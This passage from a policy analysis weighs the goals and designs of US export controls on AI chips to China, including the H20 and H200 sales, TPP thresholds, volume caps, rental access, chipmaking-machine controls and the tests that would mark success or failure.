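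Worldwide use can mean use of American chips or of American models, and selling chips to China promotes the first but hinders the second. In a July 2025 letter, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), warned that H20s could help China train powerful models and give them away until they became the global standard. A Chinese model running on Nvidia chips in Brazil would be a success under Lutnick's plan, but it is the kind of outcome Moolenaar warned about.

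Officials also undermine the goal of keeping China dependent when they announce it. TechRadar reports that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" insulted the Chinese government and contributed to tighter Chinese restrictions on the H20.

| Goal | What would have to be true | Main tool | What the tool can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large a lead as possible (2022) | China can't get or make enough chips, and good methods spread slowly | Controls on chips and chipmaking machines | A large lead in computing power, but a lead of only months in published models |
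| A small yard with a high fence (2023) | Officials can pick out a few vital goods, and other suppliers agree | A short list shared with allies | A strong barrier for the most advanced lithography machines, a weaker one elsewhere |
| Worldwide use of US technology (2025) | Foreign buyers trust the supply, and Beijing accepts dependence | Sales, with few restrictions on friendly countries | Wide use outside China, but little control over Chinese demand |
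| Chinese computing no greater than America's (January 2026) | American companies keep building data centres | Volume caps | Very likely success, because China starts with about a fifth as much |
| No Chinese military end users (February 2026) | Military and commercial users stay separate after the sale | Screening of buyers and licence conditions | Fewer direct sales to known military buyers |

### Why a ban on military users doesn't work alone

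A licensing officer can block chip sales to a weapons laboratory, but the army can still use what commercial buyers make with their chips. The Chinese army uses models from DeepSeek, a commercial company. Screening DeepSeek's customers would not have prevented this, because anyone can download its models. According to MeriTalk, Moolenaar wrote in January 2026 that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help in getting more out of its H800 chips.

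Refusing all sales might not deprive the Chinese army of chips either. Suppose China makes 100 chips a year, its army wants 10 of them, and its commercial companies want as many as they can get. If the United States sells China 70 chips and ensures that none reach the army, the army takes 10 domestic chips and the companies have 160. If the United States sells none, the army still takes 10 and only the companies have fewer chips, 90 instead of 160.

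The numbers in the example are invented, but the Chinese government does allocate scarce production. The December 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP cites a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing was rationing capacity at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, so that Huawei's orders came first. The example would fail if the army needed more chips, or better ones, than China could make. Otherwise, a total ban weakens the army mainly by weakening the commercial AI it borrows from.

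A strict ban on sales to military users also becomes a ban on sales to nearly everyone. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, would have made BIS certify that each buyer had never supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities, "directly or indirectly", and never would. The sponsors also wanted BIS to explain how it would deal with Chinese laws that oblige companies to help the security services. An official could hardly sign the certification honestly for companies on the Pentagon's list, such as Tencent and Alibaba.

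BIS's January rule avoids the problem by requiring less, so it also achieves less. Khawam cites the CNAS researchers Janet Egan and James Sanders, who think officials would struggle to verify exporters' certifications because buyers can redirect chips once they are in China. Chris McGuire, the former official who favours a complete ban, concluded that no policy on these chips could be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security". His argument is convincing if the goal is to keep chips from China's army, but a permissive policy with a low enough cap could still limit the country's total computing power.

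### Slowing an economy without saying so

Anyone who accepts that military and commercial AI overlap has a reason to slow both, but officials have often avoided saying that they aim to do so. Sullivan said in 2023 that the controls were not a "technology blockade" and that the United States was "not cutting off trade". Both statements were true of trade as a whole, but neither covered how much a shortage of AI chips would hold back Chinese companies.

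CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* notes the same gap. It says the Biden administration saw controls as a way to slow China's development of advanced AI but framed them strictly as a response to military modernisation and human rights abuses. Officials had reasons for the narrower language, since ECRA ties controls to national security and foreign policy, allies are more willing to join a military embargo than an economic one, and Beijing already accuses Washington of trying to hold China down.

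Some people outside the executive branch state the wider aim openly. In a Brookings collection of responses to Sullivan's 2023 speech, Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass, called full economic decoupling "essential". Moolenaar wrote in August 2025 that policy must "limit China's AI capabilities". Mast has moved between the two aims. At the February industry event where he spoke of military users, he also said he wanted to keep American AI from strengthening China's economy. In June he spoke of extending the American lead by denying China chips, according to a news report reposted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026).

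If export controls are meant to keep chips from weapons laboratories, they have failed if one laboratory gets them, even if Chinese AI is well behind. Controls can still slow the whole economy despite many such leaks, but supporters of that goal have to justify the harm to hospitals, schools and companies with no military role.

### Why control lists grow

The goals also affect how widely controls apply. According to CSIS, BIS added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018, 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024.

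Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons for this kind of growth in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, drawn from CoCom and visible again with China. First, civilian companies support the armed forces, so officials can always find another company that matters. Second, presidents also use controls for other purposes. BIS listed six Chinese aerospace organisations after a spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, and many of the recent additions were for supplying Russia. Third, politicians gain by accusing their opponents of leaving gaps.

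Individual officials also have an incentive to keep items on the list, because an official who removes one gets the blame if it later turns up in a missile, while nobody gets blamed for the sales lost by keeping it on. Each control then draws attention to the next gap, as the chip rules did to memory, foreign subsidiaries and rentals.

Politics started the growth arbitrarily, and political bargaining can stop it in the same way. CSIS found that after the trade truce of late 2025, the administration had effectively paused all export control actions that could be seen as affecting China. Neither the rapid growth nor the pause is evidence that officials had reassessed the military risk of each company.

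This is partly a problem of design, because controls usually stay in place until BIS acts to remove them. If they expired unless officials renewed them with fresh evidence, the list would shrink by default. The original MATCH Act would have expired after five years. But the other country could wait for a fixed expiry date, and a president who wanted to drop a useful control could let it lapse.

### What happens to a fixed limit

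The effect of a numerical limit changes even if the number stays the same. BIS evidently chose the TPP limit of 21,000 in its January rule with existing products in mind, since AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*.

The table compares this limit with the best Nvidia chip in each of three generations. The Rubin figure is an estimate based on Nvidia's published training speed. The last column shows a different rule, which always sets the limit at half the best chip's TPP.

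| Generation | Best chip's TPP | Fixed limit of 21,000 as a share of that | Moving limit at half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper (H200) | 15,832 | 133% | 7,916 |
| Blackwell (B200) | about 36,000 | 58% | 18,000 |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | 15% | 70,000 |

The fixed limit becomes much stricter relative to American chips. It would have let China buy the best Hopper chip, but a Chinese buyer now needs almost nine H200s to match the processing power of one Rubin. The moving limit stays equally strict in relative terms, so it allows better and better chips. Under that rule, BIS would have refused the H200 when it was the best chip, allowed it in the Blackwell generation, and allowed the B200 once Rubin arrived.

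As methods improve, a buyer can do more under the same fixed limit. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, two years from now one H200 could do what takes eight H200s today. The limit may therefore still protect an American lead but no longer protect against a particular danger, such as a model that can help design a weapon.

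The limit also becomes less effective as Chinese chips improve. In September 2025, Huawei announced plans for a chip in late 2028 whose promised speed implies a TPP of about 32,000. If Huawei could make it in large numbers, a ban on American chips with a TPP above 21,000 would no longer keep that level of performance out of China.

A fixed limit can also catch products that nobody meant to restrict. The October 2023 limit of 4,800 covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, and Nvidia made a slower version for China. Officials can exempt chips not sold for data centres, as AI OVERWATCH would, but buyers can still put some of those chips in servers.

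When Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, announced the H200 policy, he said that "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology" (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). Yet the rule contains no schedule for revising its limits. The H200 is now two generations behind, so the administration has arrived, without announcing it, at roughly the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022.

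### Five designs that fall short of full denial

If Congress and the president won't agree to full denial, and other countries won't join it, officials have to choose among less complete designs.

| Design | Main benefit | Main cost | Political prospects in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold tied to China's best chip | Competes with Huawei without giving China a large jump | The limit rises whenever China improves | Weak, because the administration approved the H200 instead |
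| A volume cap | Limits total computing power | Sellers lose any orders above the cap | Strong, because BIS has one and the defence bill includes it |
| Renting instead of selling | The owner can cut off access | Operators have to monitor their customers | Weak for large clusters, which BIS has just restricted |
| Controls on chipmaking machines | Limits Chinese production for years | Allied companies lose sales | Fair, after the sponsors weakened their bill |
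| Investment at home | Needs no other government's consent | Taxpayers pay, and results take years | Fair, though Congress would need to find the money |

#### Moving the threshold

Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, is the main advocate of a moving threshold. In an August 2025 letter, he proposed limiting China to chips only marginally better than the best it can make at commercial scale. BIS would set the limit from an annual intelligence assessment, using four measures it already applies to chips: processing performance, performance for a given chip area, link speed and memory bandwidth. Moolenaar argued that this would stop the Chinese army from leaping ahead while letting American companies "retain market share" (Nextgov, *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership*, 2025).

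The most serious objection is that the limit depends on a disputed estimate of what China can make, which China has strong reason to hide. SemiAnalysis's estimate of the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C implies a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 12,500. The H200's TPP is about 27% higher and its memory bandwidth about 50% higher, so an official making a generous judgment could call it one step ahead. But the committee argues in its December letter that Huawei could meet Chinese demand only by illegally obtaining chips from Taiwan. If so, a limit based on the 910C overestimates what China can make and should be lower.

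#### Capping the total

Moolenaar also wanted to hold China's computing power to 10% of America's, to avoid what he called "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". The effect of this cap depends on whether officials count all the chips each country owns or only new ones. China already has about 20% by the first measure, so BIS would have to refuse every sale. By the letter's figures, American companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips in 2025, and Huawei could make up to 200,000. Counting only new chips, the cap would therefore allow China 1.4 million that year, which would leave 1.2 million for imports, more than BIS later approved.

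BIS's January cap, set at half of American shipments, is looser in principle. Khawam reports an estimate that it would allow nearly 900,000 H200-class chips, about twice China's expected production in 2026. But the cap will stop growing when American customers stop buying those older chips.

Critics can object that officials can't enforce a true national cap without knowing how many chips China has made, smuggled and rented. That is a good reason to leave a wide margin of error, but the objection is weaker against a cap on licensed exports, because BIS can check those exports from its own records.

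#### Renting access

A buyer can use a chip for years, but a cloud company can end a rental immediately. Moolenaar therefore proposed letting Chinese customers rent chips up to the same threshold from American cloud companies, which would earn the income. The companies would check who their customers were, log each job, and block military users and attempts to train frontier models.

Renting out access to chips would give Washington more control than selling the chips outright. But a customer can download a finished model before losing access, and operators may not be able to tell from a log what the model is for. Chinese companies might also refuse to put sensitive data on computers that American officials could ask to inspect. BIS's November 2026 rule still allows small rentals, which would be enough to test whether operators can detect forbidden uses.

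#### Concentrating on machines

Chipmaking machines are easier to control than chips because there are far fewer of them and they need parts and servicing for years. The MATCH Act's sponsors favour controlling the machines. In its December letter, the Select Committee credits existing controls on machines and memory with stopping SMIC and CXMT from making the key components of AI chips at scale.

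Machine controls depend on the Dutch and Japanese governments, and they work slowly because factories can keep running the machines they have. Chip sales can undo some of the controls' effect by supplying what Chinese factories can't make. But machine controls combined with a tight cap on chip exports serve the goal of a large lead better than the other designs here, because together they limit both what China can buy and what it can build.

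#### Investing at home

Sullivan put investment and talent ahead of protection in his 2022 strategy. Hannah Dohmen, Jacob Feldgoise and Charles Kupchan, whom Lind and Mastanduno cite, go further and argue that promoting American innovation is a better long-term approach than export controls. China can retaliate more easily against an embargo than against research grants.

American research also helps Chinese developers because new methods spread, which weakens this approach. Public funding is also small compared with private spending. The $52 billion Congress provided for chips in 2022 is less than half of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026. More funding would probably do the most good where companies have little reason to pay, such as basic research and BIS's own staff. Attracting scientists costs less, but in 2025 the administration threatened to revoke many Chinese students'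 visas.

### What would count as failure?

When Sullivan asked "what does success look like?" in April 2023, he answered in terms of wages, climate, trade and poverty, and gave no test for export controls. The AI OVERWATCH bill would have required an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" to win the AI race, but it did not define winning. The table lists suggested results that would count as failure by the end of 2028, along with the closest thing to a test in the officials' own statements.

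| Goal | A result that would count as failure | Closest official test |
|---|---|---|
| As large a lead as possible | China has well over a fifth of America's computing power | Moolenaar's 10% limit |
| A small yard | The lists keep growing, and officials remove almost nothing | None in Sullivan's speeches |
| Worldwide use | Chinese chips or models win most new customers in several large markets | Lutnick's target of over half of the world's AI computing power in the United States |
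| Chinese computing no greater than America's | China overtakes the United States | The wording of BIS's January rule |
| No military end users | The army uses licensed chips, or a model trained on them | Mast's standard of zero |

Most of the tests officials have given are too easy or too hard to meet. Lutnick's test measures where computers are, which is a poor guide to whose technology other countries use. The United States already has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power, according to the Select Committee's December letter, so its share could fall by a third and still meet the target. BIS would meet its January aim even if China quadrupled its computing power while America's stayed the same. Mast's standard allows no mistakes, and officials would struggle to prove they had met it.

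AI OVERWATCH came closer to a usable measure. It would have required BIS to show the analysis behind its certification that a sale would not harm the American lead in computing power, and to assess the sale's effect on America's global market share in chips, cloud services and models. But the bill set no minimum for that lead or for market share, so an official could have approved a long series of sales that each did very little harm.

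Officials have a reasonable excuse for not publishing exact targets, because China would learn from them which figures to hide or exaggerate. They could still set targets in a classified annual report and let congressional committees compare them with the results. The intelligence assessment that Moolenaar proposed for setting chip limits would supply much of the evidence.
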